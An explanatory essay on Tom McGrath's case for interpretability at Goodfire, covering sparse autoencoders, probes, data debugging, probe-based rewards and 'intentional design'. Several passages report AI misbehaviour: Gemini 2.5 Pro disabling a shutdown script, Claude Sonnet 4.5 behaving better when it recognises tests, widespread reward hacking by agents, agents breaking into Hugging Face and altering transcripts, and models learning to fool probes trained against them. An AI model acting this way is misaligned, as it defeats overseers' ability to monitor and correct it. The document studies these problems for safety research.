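# Tom McGrath's case for interpretability as a business and an engineering discipline

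## Why McGrath started a company to test interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network works inside and why it gives the outputs it does. Tom McGrath worked on it at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He is now chief scientist of Goodfire, a company he co-founded in 2024 that sells tools for looking inside AI models. He thinks interpretability should be judged by how useful it is to people who build models, and that it can turn training from guess-and-check into engineering. Both claims rest on his bet, made after leaving DeepMind, that a business was the best way to find out what the field was worth.

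### What interpretability researchers look at

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading the weights one at a time. Researchers mostly study the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. In Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, each token (a word or piece of a word) carries a list of 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next. McGrath gave an example in August 2024 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When the input includes the name Michael Jordan, early layers combine the two words and add many facts about the man to that list. If the sentence is about his sport, later layers extract "basketball" from it. McGrath called this account an "incredibly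 low resolution sketch", and it was largely a matter of intuition at the time.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept people can name. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and when its researchers held that feature at an artificially high level, Claude kept talking about the bridge. This is an example of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by acting on its internals instead of its prompt.

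Features are hard to find because a model deals with far more than 4,096 concepts. The usual explanation is that it fits them in through superposition, which means letting their patterns overlap a little. This does little harm as long as few of them are present at once, but a single neuron may then respond to both car wheels and cat ears. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network meant to undo the overlap. It spreads the 4,096 numbers over a much larger set of slots, then rebuilds the original list from them. Its training penalises inaccurate copies and the use of many slots at once. Given a sentence about a Tuesday, a good SAE might switch on a slot for "Tuesday" and a few others and leave the rest at zero. To label a slot, researchers show another language model the snippets of text that switch it on and ask what they have in common.

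The SAE's copy is never perfect. McGrath said in 2024 that a model running on it kept around 95 percent of its predictive performance, and that the missing few percent could be the difference between a model that cost $1 million to train and one that cost $10 million.

A probe, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations, does less but is cheaper. To build one for hallucinations, which are facts the model has made up, Goodfire had a large model with web search check a set of statements once, at considerable expense. Goodfire then trained the probe to pick out the false statements from activations alone.

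### The founding argument

McGrath took a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019. He stayed until late 2023, according to his biography for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He worked on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without seeing human games, and looked inside it for concepts that human players would recognise, such as the pin. After leaving, he spent time at South Park Commons, a community in San Francisco, and wrote a document proposing an interpretability business. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at Ho's recruiting startup, RippleMatch, were having much the same idea. Balsam had found that RippleMatch could not use language models for some purposes because it could not guarantee they were unbiased. People in the field introduced the two to McGrath. The three founded Goodfire in June 2024,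 according to Contrary Research, with Ho as chief executive and Balsam as chief technology officer.

McGrath gave the earliest version of this argument in the August 2024 interview with Nathan Labenz, who disclosed that he had invested a very small sum in the company. McGrath said people had long doubted that models contained anything meaningful, or that anyone could find it if they did. Evidence against that view built up slowly, and then sparse autoencoders let researchers extract features in bulk instead of describing neurons one by one. As the doubt receded, the question became "What's it good for?" McGrath expected interpretability to have many uses, and said "the best way to test that is to start a company".

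McGrath chose a company over another laboratory because he wanted what he called contact with reality. When outsiders try to use a technique, researchers learn which ideas make a cool paper but don't work very well in practice, and which are already good enough. Those lessons set the research agenda. Balsam argued on commercial grounds that the work needs a great deal of computing power, which investors will fund. In his view, the best way to ground research in real use is to make something people will pay for.

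In the same interview, McGrath listed several reasons the bet might fail. Some concepts inside models might be impossible to interpret. Interpreting them might be possible but never worth the cost. Or some other method, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), might always do the job better. He thought the last very unlikely, and borrowed a friend's analogy: breeders improved wheat by keeping the plants they liked, and genetic engineers can now change it directly. Genetic engineering is useful where geneticists already know what a gene does. The analogy assumes that someone has equally good knowledge of a neural network, which is the point in dispute.

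A company is a fair test of what interpretability costs and whether it can compete with other methods, since a customer who can get the same result from fine-tuning will presumably do that. It is almost no test for concepts that resist interpretation, because a company can't sell explanations that no one can give.

### Normal science and its anomalies

By May 2025 McGrath was basing the argument instead on the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science known for his account of scientific revolutions. Kuhn held that most science is "normal science", in which people work within shared assumptions and produce real knowledge until results that don't fit pile up and force a change. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, McGrath said he thought interpretability had a "proto-paradigm" of this sort. It assumes that networks contain understandable things, and that features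 are directions in activation space, overlap by superposition, and connect into circuits that carry out computations. He advised continuing to do useful work within it and waiting for the anomalies.

This claim is stronger than the one from 2024, which was that the field could be judged by its usefulness. Useful work was now also supposed to reveal where the field's assumptions fail.

The record only partly supports that. McGrath's own example of a productive anomaly was "feature absorption". Researchers had trained probes to tell which letter a word begins with, and someone noticed that an SAE's feature for "starts with A" could leave out particular words, such as "aardvark", that had their own features. The discovery led to a new SAE design. Yet McGrath said the exercise looked like a "silly, niche thing to do" out of context, and no customer had asked for it. He cited another anomaly from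 a study by Josh Engels and collaborators, who projected that a substantial part of the activations would stay unexplained even if SAEs kept growing.

The most recent case comes from inside Goodfire and questions the reason for using SAEs. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, went back to Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, and argued that a neuron responding to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape common to both. If he is right, single neurons may be more readable than superposition implies. Goodfire has also published figures for language models. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Chris Potts of Stanford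 University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata's challenge began with re-examining an old model, which a university could have funded.

Balsam said in 2025 that working with customers had pushed Goodfire to sort features into types. In models trained on genomes, some features match known biological structures and many do not. Customers care whether an unmatched feature represents undiscovered biology or is only part of the model's internal computation.

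### A number to improve

McGrath completed his case in a February 2026 essay on Goodfire's blog, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Machine learning advances when researchers have a metric to improve, and interpretability had long lacked one. SAEs provided two, the share of a model's performance that the SAE's copy preserves and the number of active slots, but McGrath was already calling them "proxy numbers" in 2024. In the essay he wrote that most proposed benchmarks either measure proxies with no clear link to outcomes that matter or demand abilities that seem far off. He proposed testing instead whether interpretability tools can make training produce the desired results. This question is part of his larger plan to use interpretability during training, which he calls intentional design, and he thinks it is worth working on even while the measurements are rough.

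Training a chosen behaviour in or out of a model is a better target than the SAE numbers, because someone wants the result. But it is only as direct as the measurement of that result. Emojis in a model's answers are easy to count, while honesty is much harder to score, so researchers again need a proxy. A university group could also do this work without a customer. It could pick a behaviour, try to change it with these tools, and publish how well that went. So by 2026 the case for judging interpretability by its uses had become a somewhat weaker case for starting a company.

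### Does a useful explanation have to be true?

A tool can sell even if the explanation behind it is wrong. McGrath said the explanation can be wrong because an SAE is a poor copy of the model or because a person gives a feature the wrong label. Balsam compares an SAE to an early microscope, which gave biologists only a partial view but still taught them a great deal. He said in 2025 that Goodfire was "under no illusions that we've cracked interpretability".

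Models can arrange the days of the week on a ring, so that seven steps forward lead back to the start, but an SAE will split them into seven separate features. A customer who only wants to know when a model is dealing with Mondays can use the Monday feature and never discover the ring. For a customer who wants to change how the model behaves on every day of the week, McGrath said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, recorded in 2026, that it does little good to adjust Monday and wait for Tuesday to come up in the training data. Changing a behaviour in cases nobody looked at beforehand demands much more of an explanation than spotting a concept does, so success at it proves more. This is probably the best argument for McGrath's target.

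An intervention can succeed without showing why it worked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented "this is a test", then subtracted it. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The intervention was useful, even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model. Nanda and colleagues say the direction may also have affected misbehaviour directly, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. They doubt this, but the method's success does not rule it out.

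A failed prediction can teach more than an improved metric. The same team had predicted that probes built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and mostly they did not. This was evidence against a specific belief about SAEs, and months of improving SAE metrics had produced nothing comparable.

### DeepMind's version, with nothing to sell

Nanda and colleagues are the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, McGrath's old employer, and their post announced a change of direction much like his. They gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main goal and now judge their work by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a real aim such as detecting deception in future systems. In one such task, a model is trained to have a hidden goal, and researchers who haven't been told the goal try to find it. The team distinguishes this from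 applied interpretability, where the practical task is itself the objective. They responded to the suspicion that they were only trying to look useful to Google by saying that they have a lot of autonomy and think this approach is best.

The main thing a company adds is that other people choose the problems. A research team that sets its own tests can drift toward ones its methods do well on. The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector that catches only open admissions would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Customers also bring models that a language-model team would rarely study, such as genomic ones, and they care what a method costs to run. There is some real demand. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026,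 while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their own AI had caused security breaches.

Unlike the hidden-goal exercise, a sale doesn't test interpretability against a known right answer. It also doesn't compare interpretability with simpler methods unless someone insists. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause, and clarified the prompt. The model then complied every time, and the team hadn't needed to examine its activations. A company that sells access to activations could run the same check, but a result like this would show that the customer didn't need its product.

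An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to both versions. It argues that a field cannot measure both understanding and practical results, because the practical score "eats the other". Nanda and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that undirected curiosity may produce the largest breakthroughs. They want some of the field to keep pursuing it, but expect researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it.

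DeepMind's team and Goodfire reached different verdicts on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but they can both be right about how useful the method is. DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research after deciding that the method was not useful enough to justify the effort. Goodfire was still training SAEs on customers' models in 2025, and Balsam said that its work with a customer began with this step. The DeepMind team also found that SAEs were powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but weaker than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they wanted to find. SAEs are therefore a better fit for a laboratory that doesn't know what its genomic model has learned than for a business that wants to catch one known fault. Neither verdict settles whether the features an SAE finds are the ones the model computes with.

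## What Goodfire sells for debugging, steering and auditing models

Goodfire's first product, Ember, came out in December 2024 and sold access to features. Developers could look up features in one of Meta's Llama models, turn them up or down, or build other things with them. In one demonstration, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy, using a decision tree with only three features: "partial ownership stakes," "gradual improvement" and "business expansion." Developers still had to work out which features they needed, and some that they would have wanted for finding out why a model misbehaved were missing. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features associated with harmful content and malicious behaviour before release, though safety researchers could ask for access.

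Silico followed in April 2026 and does work closer to a researcher's. Its AI agent plans experiments on the internals of a customer's model, runs them and returns the results. Goodfire offers it for explaining predictions, debugging failures and running "health checks" that look for faults such as undertraining. Silico began as an internal tool. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, it costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month, while a research project staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures. The product page gives no figure for how often the agent's diagnoses are right, so the evidence for Silico mostly concerns its underlying methods.

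### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In June 2026, McGrath presented one of those methods in *Predictive Data Debugging*, a Goodfire blog post he wrote with Tucker Fross and Michael Byun. The post deals with preference training, a common part of post-training, which shapes how a model answers and acts after it has learned from raw text. Developers give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. But the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in many ways. If they are more helpful and also contain more links, the model may simply learn to add links.

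The main test case was Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which McGrath co-wrote, describes the procedure. Before any preference training, the researchers run a model over the pairs and use an SAE to record which features are active in each answer. SAEs tend to split one broad behaviour into many narrow features, so the researchers group features that fire together. They then sort the pairs by topic, ignoring which answer was preferred. Within each topic, they measure how much more often a group of features appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset. Without the subtraction, a feature could look important just because preferred answers are longer. This produces a list of behaviours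 that training should strengthen or weaken, each linked to the pairs responsible.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58. Its task is harder because the kinds of prompt it isolates often make up around 0.1% of the data. McGrath's post gives only the higher figure. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself and measured the change in SAE features, so they are weaker evidence of how the trained model behaves on unfamiliar prompts.

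The method found real faults. Preference training on Dolci made models more willing to help with harmful requests presented as fiction. One model refused to describe an illegal gun modification for a thriller before the training, but tried to help afterwards. The training also taught models to invent links on sensitive topics and to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions. One group of preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters sit in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The best reason to want such a tool is that it can find faults like this, which ordinary evaluations miss because nobody would think to test for them.

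A developer could also have a language model read the dataset and list anything odd. McGrath and his co-authors reply that the language model would have to guess what another model will learn, whereas their method measures it. That is plausible, but they don't compare the two approaches in the post.

### Tracing the fault and fixing it

Goodfire did make such a comparison in related work on OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model that had also learned to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to find the training pairs responsible. Removing those pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63% without hurting general performance. The method beat a language-model judge and gradient-based methods, at a tenth of the cost once the probe existed. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same pairs cut the behaviour by 78%, which suggests that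 many had been labelled the wrong way round. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

Ai2 published its own account of the Dolci study in September 2026. Goodfire had traced part of the loss of safety to individual pairs of answers in which the preferred one helped with a harmful request. This was possible because Ai2 releases the pairs, the training recipes and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. Researchers could therefore change one part of the training and compare the result with the official model. Ai2, which supplied these materials, was describing the June research, not independently replicating it. A company could apply the method to its own private data, but an outside auditor without that data could not.

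Bhalla and colleagues have four ways to fix a fault once they have found it. They can delete the data that causes it. They can add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model has less reason to learn it as a general habit, or they can steer the model's activations during training for the same purpose. They can also change the reward to r − λs, where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

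The researchers first tried these fixes on traits they had planted. They rewrote the answers to 5% of prompts to mention goblins, and the resulting model brought up goblins in about half its answers to unrelated questions. The fixes greatly reduced these mentions. Goblins are an easy target, though, because they can be identified by particular words.

Restoring the safeguards was harder. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. It kept much of the improvement in benchmark scores from preference training. The added prompt worked so rarely that the researchers dropped it from this test. Steering the preferred answers towards refusal partly backfired, because the refusal direction had less effect on the model after training. Steering the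 rejected answers worked better.

When the researchers used the reward to make a model more playful, its benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion to how strongly they applied it. When they targeted general sycophancy, a large λ lowered the scores but left sycophancy about where it had been before preference training. They also tried to remove four faults tied to particular kinds of prompt, but only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement, and it was partial. Deleting the fan fiction was not enough, probably because an earlier stage of training contained a larger batch of similar stories. Bhalla and colleagues attribute most of these failures to their assumption that concepts are independent, when in practice flattery about physics is linked to flattery in general.

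So the methods for finding problems are much more advanced than the methods for fixing them. Finding problems is still useful, because a customer who knows about a bad batch of data can rewrite it by hand.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire's best-known attempt to change a model's behaviour through its internals is an experiment on hallucinations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which McGrath again co-authored, describes the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, Google's open model. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's long answers, and another estimates whether each claim is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, did the one-off fact-checking for the probes.

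When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their grades become rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. Gemma also scores each reply for clarity and relevance, so that gibberish doesn't earn a reward. During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processes the reply. The model in training can therefore raise its grade only by changing what it writes, because the probes don't read its own activations.

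On 999 questions kept out of training, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing its answer, which prevented later errors, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the probes running and corrections inserted, but no new training, the original Gemma produced 31% fewer hallucinations. A customer who used only the trained model, without the probes, would therefore see a much smaller reduction than 58%.

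The probes detected only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were not hallucinations. The system corrected 22% of the detected hallucinations, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

Prasad and colleagues spent roughly $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The saving is impressive, but the comparison leaves out Gemini's original fact-checking, which was needed to create the probes, and Gemini with web search is an expensive alternative. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, puts the full run of about 360 steps at roughly $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with the paper.

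A cheaper option is to ask Gemma to grade its own corrections in writing. When each method chose among 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. This is better evidence for McGrath's case than the 90-fold saving, because both methods drew on the same model and reading its activations worked better than asking it. However, Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so the probes may have learned Gemini's mistakes without the evaluation detecting them.

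The side effects were small. The trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Goodfire reports no degradation on standard benchmarks, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The grading probes also still worked after training. They chose corrections about equally well using the trained model's activations or the original's, although the researchers checked this on only one training run. The dispute over McGrath's larger plan centres on a common worry that a model rewarded through a probe will learn to fool it.

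A reward can also fail without any deception. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used SAE features from a robot-control model as a reward. The features tracked the stages of a task, and the researchers could select actions that scored far higher than random ones, but the robot was no more successful. Goodfire's probes, by contrast, learned from Gemini's verdicts on truth, which linked their scores to the result people wanted.

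### Auditing what a model relies on

Auditing a model means finding out what its output depends on, which can be useful even if nobody changes the model. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire examined the model's internals and found that it relied on fragment length. Goodfire describes this as a new class of biomarkers and "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

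The model's reliance on fragment length could have been a flaw, because the way a laboratory stores and prepares blood can also affect fragment length. A model that had learned to tell one laboratory's samples from another's would look accurate until it was used at a new hospital. By looking inside the model, researchers can find the dependence and learn what to test, but they need data from more patients in other places to determine whether the dependence is sound.

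Other audits look for misconduct while a model is working. In September 2026 Goodfire published a monitor for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), on which McGrath was a senior author, describes how it works. The researchers compared activations on simple code examples and found a direction that accompanies cheating. To check its meaning, they looked for ordinary internet text that activated it strongly, and found a passage about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. They then built probes to detect this direction in agents as they worked.

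Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of their attempts at common agent benchmarks. It defined hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so the range doesn't mean that most attempts involved sabotage. More usefully, the probes caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

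Written reasoning is weak evidence when an agent can edit it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Henry concludes from the published reports that nobody looked at the model's activations. Henry partly blames immature tools, and quotes DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Goodfire's monitor targets one of those behaviours, and OpenAI has since made the company one of its outside assessors.

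Other companies also build probes. A probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed, while a second language model of similar size can double the computation for every exchange. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that screen conversations for misuse with a probe and pass the suspicious ones to a language model. DeepMind's system targeted cyberattacks, and known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time. Companies of that size can build their own monitors, so Goodfire has to offer them something better than a working probe.

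### Where a plain probe is enough

The hallucination experiment, the tracing of bad data in OLMo 2 and the reward-hacking monitor all use probes on a model's activations, and none of them needs an SAE. This fits the DeepMind team's March 2025 report, which found SAE-based probes disappointing at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Goodfire has also found that SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. Its employees Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discussed why in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast.

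The evidence is mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports better results from SAE features than from raw activations when using each feature's highest value across a text. But it also reports that first giving the model a prompt about the task considerably improved ordinary probes, especially when there were few training examples.

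The case for SAEs is stronger in data debugging, where nobody has a list of faults to train probes on. SAEs can also be more precise than probes. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model overusing bold type, an ordinary probe for bold responded to decorative formatting in general, so acting on it also reduced emojis and tables. SAE features separated these better, although they removed less of the formatting overall. Some faults can be fixed without interpretability once someone has found them. The researchers removed the fan fiction from Dolci by searching the text for telltale patterns.

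## The claim that training can become engineering, and the main objection

Most of Goodfire's methods work on the data before training or on the model after it. McGrath's larger plan, intentional design, would use interpretability during training to choose what a model learns from each example. He argued for it in his February 2026 essay for Goodfire.

### Guess-and-check

Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again, hoping their tests cover everything they care about. McGrath calls this guess-and-check. Researchers can predict roughly how much a model will improve with more computing power, but not what else it will learn. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI progress to a bus that people can't stop but can steer. McGrath thought this was too hopeful, and replied that the driver is looking in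 a fogged-up rear-view mirror and the steering wheel isn't properly connected.

McGrath's main comparison comes from control theory. An open-loop controller follows a fixed plan, as a toaster runs for the set time however brown the bread gets. A closed-loop controller measures the result and corrects it, as a thermostat does. On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath compared a model in training to a plane and the data to a gust of wind. The pilot needs an instrument that shows where the plane is heading and controls to correct its course. Interpretability would be the instrument, and a language model would be the pilot, because no person could inspect every example.

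Training already has some feedback. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, corrects the model's prediction errors at every step, and guess-and-check is also a feedback loop, though a slow one. But during the run, nobody measures what else the data teaches the model. A thermostat with a bad thermometer holds a room at the wrong temperature, and in the same way, using such measurements to correct training helps only if they are accurate.

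McGrath also returns to his 2024 analogy of selective breeding and genetic engineering, and now applies it to training. A breeder who selects for yield also gets whatever traits come with it, so the analogy implies that engineering would make training more precise as well as faster. It also assumes that a model's traits can be separated. McGrath denies that he wants to write networks by hand or build human rules into them. Gradient descent would still do the learning, with extra computation used to decide which lessons to keep.

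Eric Ho makes a broader engineering claim for the company in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. He discusses understanding, auditing and editing networks at the level of features, and argues that interpretability will be critical as AI takes on mission-critical roles. McGrath focuses on training in his essay, and promises "something closer to a science of targeted instruction".

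### The pirate example

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire uses an SAE to separate the maths from the pirate talk. Each SAE feature has a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the model's list of activations for each token. The gradient at a token is another list of the same length, giving the change in those activations that would make the model fit the text better.

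The inner product of two lists is what you get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It is large when the lists point the same way. The score for feature i is:

sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ aᵢₜ (dᵢ · gₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, dᵢ is the feature's direction, gₜ is the gradient at token t, and aᵢₜ is how active the feature is at that token. A positive score means training on the text would strengthen the feature.

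The numbers below are invented, and the lists have two entries instead of thousands. The maths direction is (1, 0), the pirate direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the text has only two tokens.

| | "matey" | "seven" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1) | |
| Maths: activation × inner product | 0 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Pirate: activation × inner product | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.32 = 0.32 | 0.76 |

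Training on this text would push the model towards pirate talk almost twice as hard as towards maths. In Goodfire's real example, the gradient also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with pirates or maths. A developer who says "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" could have a language model read the feature labels and pick which features to block.

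The formula gives a score of zero to any feature that is inactive throughout the text, however strongly the gradient points along that feature's direction. The method could therefore miss a trait that the model would learn from the text even though the text doesn't display it. This matters because one of McGrath's reasons for wanting intentional design is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. He calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better ways to read gradients.

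### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

McGrath says the obvious next step, subtracting the pirate direction from the gradient, works very poorly. The training text is still full of pirate talk, so the model can reduce its errors by learning it, and many parts of the network can help produce it. If developers block one route halfway through the network, training will strengthen a later one.

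Overlapping directions cause a second problem. With the invented numbers, removing the pirate direction from the gradient at "seven" would also cut the push towards maths there from 0.4 to about 0.21.

McGrath's principle is that developers should change what a model has reason to learn from its data, rather than fight backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradient. His favourite example is inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. Rewarding a cheat that the instructions forbid also teaches the model to ignore instructions, so developers remove that lesson by permitting the cheat.

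McGrath still counts this as open-loop control because developers attach the same prompt to every example, whether or not it is relevant. With intentional design, they would read the gradient first and then choose the remedy. Following the principle does not guarantee success either, since such prompts rarely restored the safeguards that models lost in training on Dolci.

According to the essay, algorithms exist that can keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. McGrath names several techniques as inspiration but demonstrates only the measurement, not the selection. He concedes that a developer could solve this toy problem in other ways, such as generating maths solutions in plain English. He claims that intentional design would have the advantage of working example by example, inside the training run, with no extra data.

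### Where the comparisons break down

McGrath admits that the instrument is incomplete. SAEs break up curved structures such as the ring of weekdays. Numbers may lie along a helix, in which case an SAE feature for "about five" covers only one patch of the curve, being partly active at three, strongest at five and weaker again at six. Descriptions of calculations are also fragmentary. Researchers can trace how a model adds 17 and 54, and then 13 and 99, and still lack an account of how it adds numbers in general.

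Long agent runs are another gap. An agent picks each step partly at random, so the gradient can't pass back through its choices, and the number of possible runs is enormous. Developers also can't read the data in advance, because the agent generates it by acting. McGrath says interpretability must deal with such runs to stay relevant to the most advanced models, and that little work has been done on this.

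He considers drift perhaps the hardest gap. A feature can change its meaning during training while other parts of the model adapt to it, so a label that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. The plane comparison fails here, since steering by an altimeter doesn't change what it measures.

Another problem with the genetic comparison is that some traits don't separate cleanly. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, could not separate flattery about physics from flattery in general. McGrath claims only that present techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours, and that broad traits such as verbosity or caution are relatively easy. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, when a model has already formed most of its concepts. "Engineering" therefore describes where he hopes the work will lead.

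### Are networks easier to read than researchers thought?

If Nick Cammarata is right, the instrument could be much better than SAEs suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. One founding example was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also made ordinary improvements to Inception v1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

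He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of neurons' activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Chris Potts's complaint that this was little more than a hunch had some merit in October, but it has had less since November, when Goodfire published a technical companion that McGrath co-wrote. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave a judge model only the descriptions. The judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text,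 which makes the task easier.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

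Jacob Hilton's objection is harder to answer. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he thinks people still understand almost nothing about how a leading model works, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Potts also said that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neither critic simply rejects the idea that networks contain readable parts. A person may know what every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce a lie. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question.

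The problem grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model is "cleaner" by Goodfire's measure, but an auditor would have about twenty times as many neurons to examine. testingthewaters adds that Goodfire's results may depend on the texts it used, and suggests testing gibberish and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An auditor would care most about unusual inputs like these.

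Neurons are attractive for intentional design because they are part of the model itself, so researchers could avoid the reconstruction errors of an SAE. But all of these studies examined models that nobody had trained to produce particular readings on an interpretability tool, so they don't show whether neurons would stay readable under such training.

### The objection to training on interpretability

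In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Satya Benson asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks of what safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique". These researchers warn that if developers train a model to score well on an interpretability technique, the technique eventually stops working.

Suppose a probe detects lying and training penalises whatever the probe detects. The model can improve its score by lying less or by lying in a way that the probe misses, and the probe's reading is the same in both cases. One person who answered Benson said that the selection pressure moves into "the parts that you don't know about".

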